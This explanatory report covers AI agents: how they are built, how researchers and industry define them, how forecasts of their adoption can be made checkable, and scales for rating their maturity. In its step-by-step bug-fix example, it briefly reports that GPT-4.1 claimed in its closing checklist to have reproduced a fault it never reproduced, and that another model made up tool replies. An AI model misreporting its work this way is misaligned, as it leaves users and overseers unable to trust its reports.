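# AI agents as a forecasted technology: how they are defined, how their maturity is judged, and why predictions differ

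## What an AI agent is and what a forecast about one must specify

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions in an environment, usually through software tools. A person might ask one to find and fix a bug in a program, or to find a product online and buy it. Developers have built agents for research, software engineering, robot control and customer service, and examples include Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

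Forecasters try to predict when AI agents will be able to do particular kinds of work and how widely people will use them. Their dates differ by years, partly because they disagree about the technology itself. They also often mean different things by an agent "doing a job" and don't specify what would count.

### The model, the tools and the loop

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces text in response to the text it receives. On its own, the model can only produce output; it cannot open a file or send an email. Developers let it use tools by having it write tool calls, which name a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, for instance a command to run a certain file. Ordinary software detects the call, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

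That surrounding software is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the tools, records what has happened so far and runs the model in a loop. The model produces some reasoning and an action, the scaffold carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as an observation. The model then produces its next action. Simon Willison, who collects definitions of agents on his weblog, settled on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model.

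*ReAct* (2022) was an early statement of the pattern. It distinguishes an action on the environment from a thought, which changes nothing outside the model and so returns no observation. The loop usually ends when the model submits its work. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang note in Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* that developers also commonly set a maximum number of rounds.

### A small bug fix, step by step

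*SWE-rebench* (2025) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing coding agents. Every tested model receives instructions that include a short demonstration of the whole loop, which is a teaching example rather than a recorded run. In it, a user reports that a Python script meant to print the first ten prime numbers seems to have a bug.

1. The agent creates a file and copies the script into it. Even this can fail, because the scaffold accepts only one command at a time, in a fixed format. In a real run that *SWE-rebench* reproduces, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct kept sending several commands at once, made up the replies it should have waited for, and got stuck in formatting errors. The fault can also lie with the scaffold: *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) describes runs in which the scaffold carried out only the last of several valid commands and so submitted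 the work too early.

2. The agent runs the script and gets 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13. The fault is now visible, since 4, 6, 8 and 9 are not prime. Agents sometimes skip this step. GPT-4.1, in another run from *SWE-rebench*, had instructions to reproduce the reported error with a script; it edited the code without doing so, ran the existing tests, and then wrote in its closing checklist that it had reproduced the fault by inspecting the code. Skipping is not always fatal. In *Multi-SWE-bench* a failure to reproduce the bug often went with a failure to fix it, though two Claude models sometimes edited the code directly and still succeeded.

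3. The agent finds the cause and changes one line. The script looks for divisors of a number from 2 up to its square root, but a Python range leaves out its upper end, so for 9 the script tries 2 and stops before 3. Extending the range by one cures this. An edit can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, give the case of a model that means to replace one occurrence of a function call while the scaffold silently changes every match.

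4. The agent runs the script again and gets the correct list, ending in 29. On a larger program the output may be too long for the scaffold to pass on whole, and Gupta and colleagues point out that the part it cuts may contain the failed test.

5. The agent goes through a checklist and submits, which ends the session. Its closing message is not proof of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome: an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

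The demonstration takes six commands, but a longer task has more steps at which an agent can make a mistake. If, for illustration, each step had a 98% chance of success and any failure ruined the task, an agent would complete a six-step task about 89% of the time and a hundred-step task about 13% of the time. Real agents can do better because a failed test or an error message gives them a chance to go back and correct the mistake. A forecast therefore depends as much on how often agents recover from mistakes as on how often they make them.

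### Chatbots and fixed workflows

A chatbot that only answers would return a corrected version of the faulty script as text. The correction might well be right, but the user would have to copy it, run it and report back if it failed.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, measured how much a model gains from acting in a loop. They tested GPT-4 Turbo in three setups on 300 repair tasks from real Python projects. When a search program picked out relevant files and the model had to write its repair in one attempt, it solved 2.67% of the tasks. When it could act repeatedly through an ordinary command line, it solved 11%. With search and editing commands that the researchers had designed for language models, it solved 18%. The average cost per solved task was $0.13 in the single-attempt setup and $1.67 with the specially designed commands.

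Small choices in the scaffold also changed the score. Yang and colleagues' standard version shortened all but the five most recent observations to one line each. When they kept the full history instead, the score fell from 18% to 15%. Although the model is old and agents have improved enormously since, it scored nearly seven times as high in one arrangement as in another, so a forecast that specifies a model but not its scaffold leaves out a large part of what determines the result.

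In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, whereas an agent decides it while working. For the prime-number script, a programmer could write code that always sends the script to a model, receives a new version, runs it once and passes the result to a person. The model would write the repair, but it could not decide to look at a second file or try again. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters most, and agents for open-ended tasks, where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Some of its customers call both "agents", so a count of agents in use may include workflows.

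### Capability, reliability, autonomy and adoption

"Agents can fix software bugs" is a claim about capability if it means that some agent has done so at least once. It is a claim about reliability if it means that an agent succeeds consistently when the same or similar work comes round again. Anthropic works through an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. The chance that it succeeds in all three of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. (Both sums assume that the attempts are independent.)

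Which figure matters depends on the work. A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent try three times and keep the version that passes. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets one attempt, and the company needs nearly all such attempts to succeed.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving its steps. It differs from capability, as shown by Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. According to Willison's description of the launch, Operator frequently asked users to confirm before continuing, and OpenAI's staff took over the browser to enter the credit card details for a purchase. The purchase went through, but with a person at hand throughout. Some definitions require an agent to be autonomous. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "little to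 no human oversight", which would seem to exclude an agent whose user approves every action.

Adoption means who uses agents, for what, and how much. It can lag well behind capability for reasons that tests of skill don't measure. One is cost. Willison quotes Anthropic's figures from June 2025, which show that an agent typically used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a chat, and a system of several agents about fifteen times as many. Another reason is the risks from agents, which the *Singapore Consensus* calls a leading bottleneck to their adoption. Adoption can also run ahead of reliability, because a firm may find an agent that fails one time in four well worth having if its mistakes are easy to spot.

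### What a checkable forecast contains

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that we "may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the prediction had failed. A defender could dispute that, because the prediction contains little that anyone could check except the date. "May see" is compatible with any outcome, and "join the workforce" could describe a pilot project at one company or a product that millions use at work. The word "agent" is just as vague. In October 2025 Simon Willison accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. One day later he came across the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying that agents would take about a decade, by which Karpathy meant agents that one could hire like an employee or an intern.

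A forecast that others can check needs a quantity (such as the share of firms that use agents), a threshold, and a date by which the quantity must reach it. It also needs a probability, because "likely" may mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. Finally, it needs resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which set the standard for questions on that forecasting website, call these criteria "the backbone of any forecasting question".

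Writing the rule is harder than it looks. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* shows that "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to any of three events: the self-driving taxi company issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying its first paying passenger. These events would fall months apart.

A forecast may be ambiguous even if it has a numerical threshold and a firm date. The Effective Altruism Forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" covered, and an arbiter had to decide.

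For agents, the criteria should also specify the test conditions. Gupta and colleagues found that models solved roughly 5 to 10% more of one benchmark's tasks when the researchers lifted its limits on memory and time, a difference that could easily push a score past a threshold. The headline also needs care, because many readers see nothing else. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check for whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

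A forecaster could turn "Agents will join the workforce" into at least three checkable statements and would attach a probability to each. The thresholds here are illustrative. Each statement has a deadline of 31 December 2027 and counts as false if the necessary figures have not been published by then.

1. An organisation independent of the developer publishes a test of 100 office tasks, each of which takes a skilled employee a full working day, and one agent completes at least 80 of them, without human help, on all three of its attempts.
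2. The US Census Bureau reports that at least 20% of firms with 50 or more employees had an agent carry out some task in the previous month without an employee approving each action.
3. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an estimate that firms using agents produce at least 5% more per hour worked than comparable firms without them.

An agent could reach the test threshold while the Census figure stayed low, if firms judged agents too costly or too risky. The Census figure could also pass 20% with no agent near the test threshold, because it would include firms that used agents only for ten-minute tasks. Both could happen without the gain in output, for instance if employees spent the time they saved checking the agents' work. A forecaster could give the three statements probabilities of 70%, 40% and 10% without contradiction, and someone who had asked only about "joining the workforce"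 might report any of those numbers.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was well chosen, because an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many questions whose outcomes are known. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts across many subjects. A median forecast is the middle forecast of a group or, for a single forecaster, the date by which that person thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening.

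Forecasters of AI agents use four kinds of evidence. Controlled tests measure capability and reliability on set tasks. Records of real use show adoption, and sometimes how closely people supervise the work. Expert surveys and forecasting panels collect the judgement of people who have weighed such evidence themselves. Trend models extrapolate past measurements under stated assumptions.

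## Definitions of an agent in research, industry and forecasting questions

All four kinds of evidence depend on which systems count as agents. Researchers were arguing about this long before language models could use tools. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two early researchers on software agents, warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" if the field didn't discuss what it meant. Thirty years later Bent (2025) quoted the warning in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* and argued that the word was no longer useful.

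### Early definitions and the thermostat

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) gives the broadest of the well-known definitions, in which an agent is anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and ...". An effector is whatever the system acts with, such as a motor or a switch. A thermostat is an agent by this definition because it has a temperature sensor and a switch for the heating.

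Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every computer program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting. This may not have troubled Russell and Norvig, who offered the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Maes (1995), in *Artificial life meets entertainment*, defines autonomous agents more strictly, as computational systems that sense and act on their own in a complex, changing environment and thereby achieve the goals their designers gave them. A mechanical thermostat does not qualify, because a metal strip bending with the heat is not computation. A digital thermostat might, if it runs in a house where draughts and opened windows keep changing the conditions.

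Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs, but a thermostat meets all of its conditions. The thermostat is part of an environment, the room. It senses the temperature and acts on it by switching the heating on and off, and it keeps doing so over time. Its agenda is to hold the chosen temperature, and Franklin and Graesser allow that a person chose it. Its actions also affect what it senses later, since the heating changes the next reading. They accepted that a thermostat counts as an agent, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

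A payroll program, by contrast, is not an agent under this definition, because the payslips it produces don't normally change the data it reads next, and it runs once and then waits until someone starts it again. For the same reasons, a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, though one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be. Franklin and Graesser thought the resulting class was still too large to be very useful, and suggested narrowing it by adding properties such as learning or the ability to communicate.

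The condition that an agent's actions must affect what it senses later is still useful, because it distinguishes a coding agent, which responds to the results of its actions, from a model that answers once.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear line between "agents" and models such as GPT-4, so their 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the better it can achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision.

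"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" divides agenticness into four components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. A system that answers analytical questions about both law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. One that plays any board game expertly handles greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Human customer-service staff are more adaptable than a rule-based phone system because they can deal with unforeseen requests. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances has more independent execution than one that always needs a driver. The definition includes no rule for weighing the components against each other.

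People who adopt the scale tend to reintroduce a boundary between agentic and non-agentic systems. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) use the four components in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, but write that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, while a system that carried out a whole literature review from one broad request would. That distinction may be sensible, but Shavit and colleagues deliberately did not set such a boundary.

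Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and drew four dimensions from them:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have an effect on it. It depends on how much the system can change and on where it acts: in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or directly in the physical world.
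- Goal complexity rises when a system has to break a goal into subgoals and balance them against each other.
- Generality is the range of different tasks that the system can handle.

Generality is partly their own addition. They acknowledge that not every definition mentions it, and Shavit and colleagues treat it as a separate concept from agenticness.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then rated four real systems, giving each a profile instead of a single score. Waymo's self-driving car rated higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, matched Claude on autonomy but could do nothing outside its game. None of the three is clearly the most agentic. Each profile describes the whole system, so it can change overnight when a developer gives the model new tools, which raises the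 system's efficacy without changing the model.

Defining agency as a spectrum helps forecasters describe what will improve, but is less helpful for writing yes-or-no questions. Bent tries to serve both purposes by setting minimum requirements for being an agent and placing the systems that meet them on a spectrum.

Her complaint starts from two papers at the same AI conference that both centred on "agents" but had almost nothing in common except the word. One linked several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. The other used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful behaviour, to train agents to play hide and seek and find treasure.

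Bent requires an agent to take actions that change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way. It must also pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, adjusting as circumstances change. Finally, it must keep and update a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements are then rated on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and "temporal coherence", which means staying consistent over time with the help of memory.

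Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems do not qualify as agents. A standard robot vacuum cleaner does, because it stores a map, returns to its charger when the battery runs low and works for long stretches on its own, although it hardly learns. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case whose status depends on the implementation.

The first requirement depends heavily on the word "meaningful", and Bent concedes that the field still lacks robust measures for deciding what counts as meaningful. Bent holds that chatbots typically have no meaningful effect on their environment, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a higher efficacy rating than AlphaGo because the chatbot's answers influence what people think and decide. They disagree over whether changing a reader's mind counts as acting on the world, and more testing of chatbots wouldn't settle that.

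Bent also considers the objection that a stricter definition would exclude valuable research, and replies that the term's breadth now hinders discussion more than it helps. She accepts a second objection, that nobody can impose terminology on a field as scattered and fast-moving as AI, and hopes that researchers will adopt the framework because they find it useful.

### Tools in a loop, and the official wording

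Software developers did settle on a definition around the same time, though a different one, and nobody had to enforce it. In September 2025, Willison (2025) announced in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that he could use the word without explaining it, after years of reluctance. He had once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. He eventually accepted the tools-in-a-loop definition given earlier.

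Willison's definition includes a goal because the loop needs a stopping point. He considered adding that a user must set the goal, but decided against it because in some products one model sets goals for another. He also saw no need to require memory, since the record of earlier steps already gives the model a short-term memory.

This definition is appealing because it describes how someone built the system. A programmer can check it by reading the code, without judging how clever or independent the system is. But the definition ignores whether the system succeeds. The model in the earlier example that kept sending badly formatted commands was an agent by this standard, though a poor one. The definition may also be too broad. A reader commenting on simonw, Willison's newsletter, objected that an ordinary chatbot runs tools in a loop when someone asks it to recommend restaurants in a city.

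Outside software development, people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a human employee. Willison likes this sense least, because an AI system can't take responsibility for a mistake as a person can. He considers OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion about the term. Its chief executive describes agents as systems that can do work for you independently, its ChatGPT agent product operates a web browser, and its developer toolkit comes closer to the "tools in a loop" definition.

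Official bodies have mostly chosen looser wording. The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, collected the features that existing definitions mention most often. In the passage that Inria Chile (2026) quotes, AI agents perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals and adapt when inputs or contexts change. The paper treats "agentic AI" as a separate concept. In a January 2026 request for information, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described AI agent systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments.

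Singapore's government acknowledged in its January 2026 framework that there is no consensus on what defines an agent (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework describes agents as usually planning and acting with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has defined. Read strictly, the condition that a user defines the goal would exclude the case that led Willison to drop the user from his definition.

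Phrases such as "a degree of" suit guidance that has to stay valid as products change, but they work poorly in survey questions because almost any amount of independence satisfies them.

### Agent washing

Loose definitions also benefit sellers. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes "agentic AI" as an umbrella term for everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows. It warns that organisations may buy something whose abilities and risks differ from what they expected.

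The consulting firm Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for vendors' practice of selling ordinary automation or chatbots as agents. Gartner analyst Jan Snoeckx made a similar complaint about supply chain planning software, MHL News reports. He said that a truly autonomous planning system would have to generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most current "agentic" features instead help people phrase queries or offer them recommendations. Snoeckx thought that vendors promising fully autonomous planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

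In June 2025 Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agentic AI were real. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most 6.5%. The figure deserves some caution because Gartner sells advice to the buyers it was warning, and its announcement didn't include a list of the 130 or a test that someone else could apply. The estimate is also a count of vendors. A few large ones could supply most of the agents people use, so the estimate doesn't imply that more than nine in ten agents in use are fake.

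### Five systems under four definitions

Survey results also depend on what firms count as an agent. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the accounting firm KPMG showing that the share of organisations that had deployed agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Some of that rise must be new software, but some could be managers learning to call their existing software an agent, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to separate these effects.

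The table applies four definitions to five systems. The chatbot can search the web several times before it answers but can't change anything there. The fixed workflow sends every incoming invoice to a language model, copies the total into the accounts and stops. The group consists of a lead agent that divides a programming job among several others. Franklin and Graesser classified the thermostat themselves. Most of the other classifications come from applying the wording of the definitions, and some are debatable. The last column shows how many of 100 hypothetical firms use the system in that row or one in a lower row.

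| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Tools in a loop (Willison) | Bent's minimum requirements | Firms counted if the line is drawn here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No, it has no language model | No, it reacts without planning | 100 |
| Chatbot with search | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No, it leaves no lasting change | 70 |
| Fixed workflow | Yes | No | No, a programmer chose the steps | No, it doesn't plan | 50 |
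| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, while it runs | Yes | Yes, if it keeps track of its work between sessions | 25 |
| Group of cooperating agents | Yes | Yes, and perhaps each member too | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | 6 |

The chatbot is the hardest case to classify under Franklin and Graesser's definition. Its first search affects what it reads next, which supports calling it an agent. But after answering, it is idle until the next question, much as the payroll program is idle until the next month.

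Suppose someone forecasts that half of all firms will use agents by the end of 2027. In the invented population, this is already true if the least advanced system that counts as an agent is a thermostat, a chatbot or a workflow. If it is a coding agent, the number of firms using agents would have to double. If it is a group of cooperating agents, the number would have to grow more than eightfold. Three forecasters could apply these different definitions to the same firms and still agree about what each firm has installed.

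The real definitions don't divide the table at a single row. The "tools in a loop" definition includes the chatbot but excludes the workflow below it. If 15 of the 25 firms whose most advanced system is a workflow also use the chatbot, this definition gives 60 firms, a number not in the last column. The choice of definition also limits how much the share can grow. A forecaster who starts from 25% can expect the share to double, which is impossible from 70%.

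Counting the agents themselves is harder. Salesforce, a business software company, set out to deploy one billion agents by the end of 2025, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, but it is unclear what would count as one agent in such a total. Franklin and Graesser already had this problem with Sumpy, a program that looked after a computer's files. Separate parts of Sumpy wandered through the file system, compressed files, made backups and put the program to sleep when the system was busy. Franklin and Graesser regarded it as both one agent and a system of several. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection a remark by Boris Mann that saying one has "11 AI agents" means about as much as saying one has 11 spreadsheets.

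### What forecasters ask about instead

Most forecasting questions don't use the word "agent". They describe something that a sufficiently good agent could do and ask when it will happen. These questions still work if developers abandon language models or loops, but each one is about a different achievement.

Metaculus has a long-running question on the first "weakly general AI". It requires one system to pass four tests:

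1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges hold a text conversation and try to tell the machine from a person.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
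4. It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. Only the game involves acting over many steps. The criteria don't cover office software, long projects, cost or whether anyone would employ the system. The clause about training data is also awkward, because developers now train models on enormous amounts of text from the web. A model might be far better at mathematics than the question demands and still fail because its training data contained ten or more exams.

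The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, uses a milestone called the "automated coder". This is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work), though the company need not dismiss anyone. An AI that writes most of the code doesn't qualify if any of the coding staff's duties still need an engineer. The AI doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running, which is a large part of AI research, or do any job outside software. Outsiders would find the milestone hard to verify because the best evidence would be inside the company.

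The "drop-in remote worker" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined an agent that joins a company like a new employee, goes through induction, talks to colleagues in the company's chat and uses its software. It would independently complete large projects that would take a person weeks. This is a high standard, close to that of Karpathy, whose list of what agents lacked in 2025 included the ability to remember something after being told once. The definition is incomplete as a forecasting question because Aschenbrenner didn't specify which jobs the agent must do, how often it may fail or how much supervision it may need. Two honest judges could therefore disagree by years about when it had arrived.

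The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, sets the broadest standard of the four. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay AGI. The definition does not require physical work or adoption, but most of the institute's expert panel must agree that such a system exists.

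The institute also asks forecasters to assume that AGI will arrive before 2100 when they estimate its arrival date, which makes the answers easy to misread. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, their median date under that assumption is the date by which they give AGI only a 40% chance of existing (half of 80%). Their median date without the assumption would be later.

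A coding agent could meet the automated coder milestone but be so bad at bookkeeping that it wouldn't count as AGI under the institute's definition. A drop-in worker might be valuable to thousands of firms while being only average at its job. Neither would need to be able to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. When forecasters give different years for these milestones, some of the gap exists because they are answering different questions, and that part has to be subtracted to see how much they disagree.

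### Whether a measurable outcome makes definitions unnecessary

One could argue that forecasters don't need to define an agent if they can measure the outcome. A test with 100 office tasks has the same result whether the people running it call the system an agent, an assistant or a program. Russell and Norvig's relaxed attitude to the definition would then be right.

This is largely correct for tests of capability but not for adoption, where the word "agent" is usually part of what is being measured. The earlier Census example, about agents that act without an employee's approval, has a threshold, a date and a named source. Yet a firm with the invoice workflow from the table could answer either way, because the workflow acts without approval but is an agent under only some definitions. The answer therefore depends on the definition each respondent uses, and these will differ.

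Respondents may also change what they count as an agent between surveys. A manager might report a search chatbot as an agent in 2025 but no longer count it as one by 2027. The share of respondents who report using agents could then fall even as firms used more agents of every kind. A forecaster who had extrapolated the earlier figures would get the answer wrong despite having predicted the technology correctly.

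A measurable outcome can also differ from what people wanted to know. The developer, at least, can measure whether a system meets the clause about SAT exams, but someone who cared about useful agents would learn little from the result. People need some idea of what an agent is to notice this mismatch.

A survey can ask about agents before the field agrees on a single definition if it leaves out the word and describes the behaviour: "In the past month, did any software at your firm choose its own sequence of steps and use it to change a file, record or order, without an employee approving each step?" That question would exclude the thermostat, the search chatbot and the invoice workflow, and would include the coding agent if it worked without step-by-step approval. Respondents would be judging the same behaviour, though some cases would remain doubtful, such as software that picks between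 two sequences a programmer wrote in advance.

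## Scales for rating how mature an agent is

People who agree that a system is an agent may still disagree about how advanced it is. Researchers, companies and consultants have devised scales to rate this, most with five or six levels. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled underwater machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can guide both regulators and an industry.

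The scales for AI agents rate different things: how little an agent involves its user, how much it can do, how ready it is for everyday use, how much people expect of it, and what share of a body of work it has taken over. Level 3 on one scale therefore does not correspond to a fixed level on another.

### Autonomy, by the user's role or the model's control

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine asking an agent with the same model and tools at every level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT.

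1. **Operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent does the planning and the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control.
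4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or permission for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and can shut it down, but has no other influence.

Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at level 2, despite its name. The supervised purchase at its launch fits that rating.

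In this example, the model and tools are the same at every level, so the levels differ only in what the developer lets the agent do alone. A higher level isn't always better. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work, and level 4 to work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. At level 4, though, users who approve actions all day may start approving them without reading them. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

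They also propose finding an agent's level by experiment. Testers choose a pass mark and first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise they repeat the tasks with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. For example, if the pass mark is 80% and the agent solves 60% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it is at level 3.

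This experiment measures the least help an agent needs, which should fall as agents become more capable. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement the developer built in, so an agent that passed the test alone would still be a low-autonomy product if its developer made it consult the user before every step.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rates agents by how much control over a program has passed to the model. At the lowest level, the "simple processor", the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as in the invoice workflow from the previous section. A "router" picks between paths that a programmer wrote, and at the "tool call" level the model chooses a function and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" decides what to do next and whether to continue. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code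 and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should stop short of the top level because risks to people grow as control passes to the system. It is not entirely clear how many systems this would rule out. In their table, a model reaches the top level by creating and executing new code, which coding agents do routinely. In the text, however, they describe fully autonomous agents as running their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent that works in a sealed-off copy of a project arguably stays within them.

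### Capability, by comparison with people or by type of skill

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate performance and generality separately in *Levels of AGI*. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, and level 1 ("Emerging") is roughly the standard of an unskilled person. Level 2 ("Competent") requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 ("Expert") the 90th and level 4 ("Virtuoso") the 99th. A system at level 5 ("Superhuman") outperforms everyone.

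A narrow system has to meet the standard in only one field, while a general system has to meet it across most tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces examples of narrow systems, including the writing checker Grammarly, rated Expert, AlphaGo, rated Virtuoso, and the chess program Stockfish, rated Superhuman. The general systems of 2024 were only Emerging.

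These percentiles are less exact than they look, because calculating one requires a list of tasks and a group of people who have done them, and "most tasks" doesn't specify which tasks. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to measure AGI on a firmer empirical basis by first setting out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

OpenAI's scale became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees five stages:

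1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.
3. Agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can help with invention.
5. Organisations can do the work of a whole organisation.

At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. The stages don't have to come in this order. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has helped scientists make discoveries, although it can't hold a conversation or carry out tasks for days. The word "agent" doesn't indicate how mature a system is either, because Morris and colleagues use it for the highest level of a separate scale that rates autonomy.

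The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI systems on nine separate scales with five levels each, covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. The experts who applied the scales put the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on each.

Even one of these scales combines several abilities. The OECD's language scale considers the meaning a system can handle, whether it works with speech as well as text, how many languages it covers, and how well it accesses knowledge, reasons about it and learns. A model that writes well in fifty languages but learns nothing from its conversations is therefore hard to place on the scale.

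For agents in particular, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, present a five-level hierarchy by Ritchie and colleagues:

1. Tool use: the agent calls the right tools with the right inputs and uses the results.
2. Planning: it breaks a complex task into parts and carries out the plan.
3. Adaptability: it notices that an approach is failing and changes it.
4. Groundedness: it keeps track of the situation over a long session without inventing facts.
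5. Common sense: it draws sensible conclusions that go beyond its instructions.

Levels 3 and 4 cover failures that matter a lot in long tasks. But an agent can succeed at level 5 while failing at level 1, for example by sensibly guessing what a user wants and then calling a tool that doesn't exist.

### Readiness and expectations

NASA began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s. The scale has nine levels, starting with the first observation of a basic principle (level 1). Later levels include an experimental proof of concept (3), validation in a laboratory (4) and demonstration in a realistic environment (6). At level 7, engineers demonstrate a prototype in the setting where people will use it, and at level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in normal operation.

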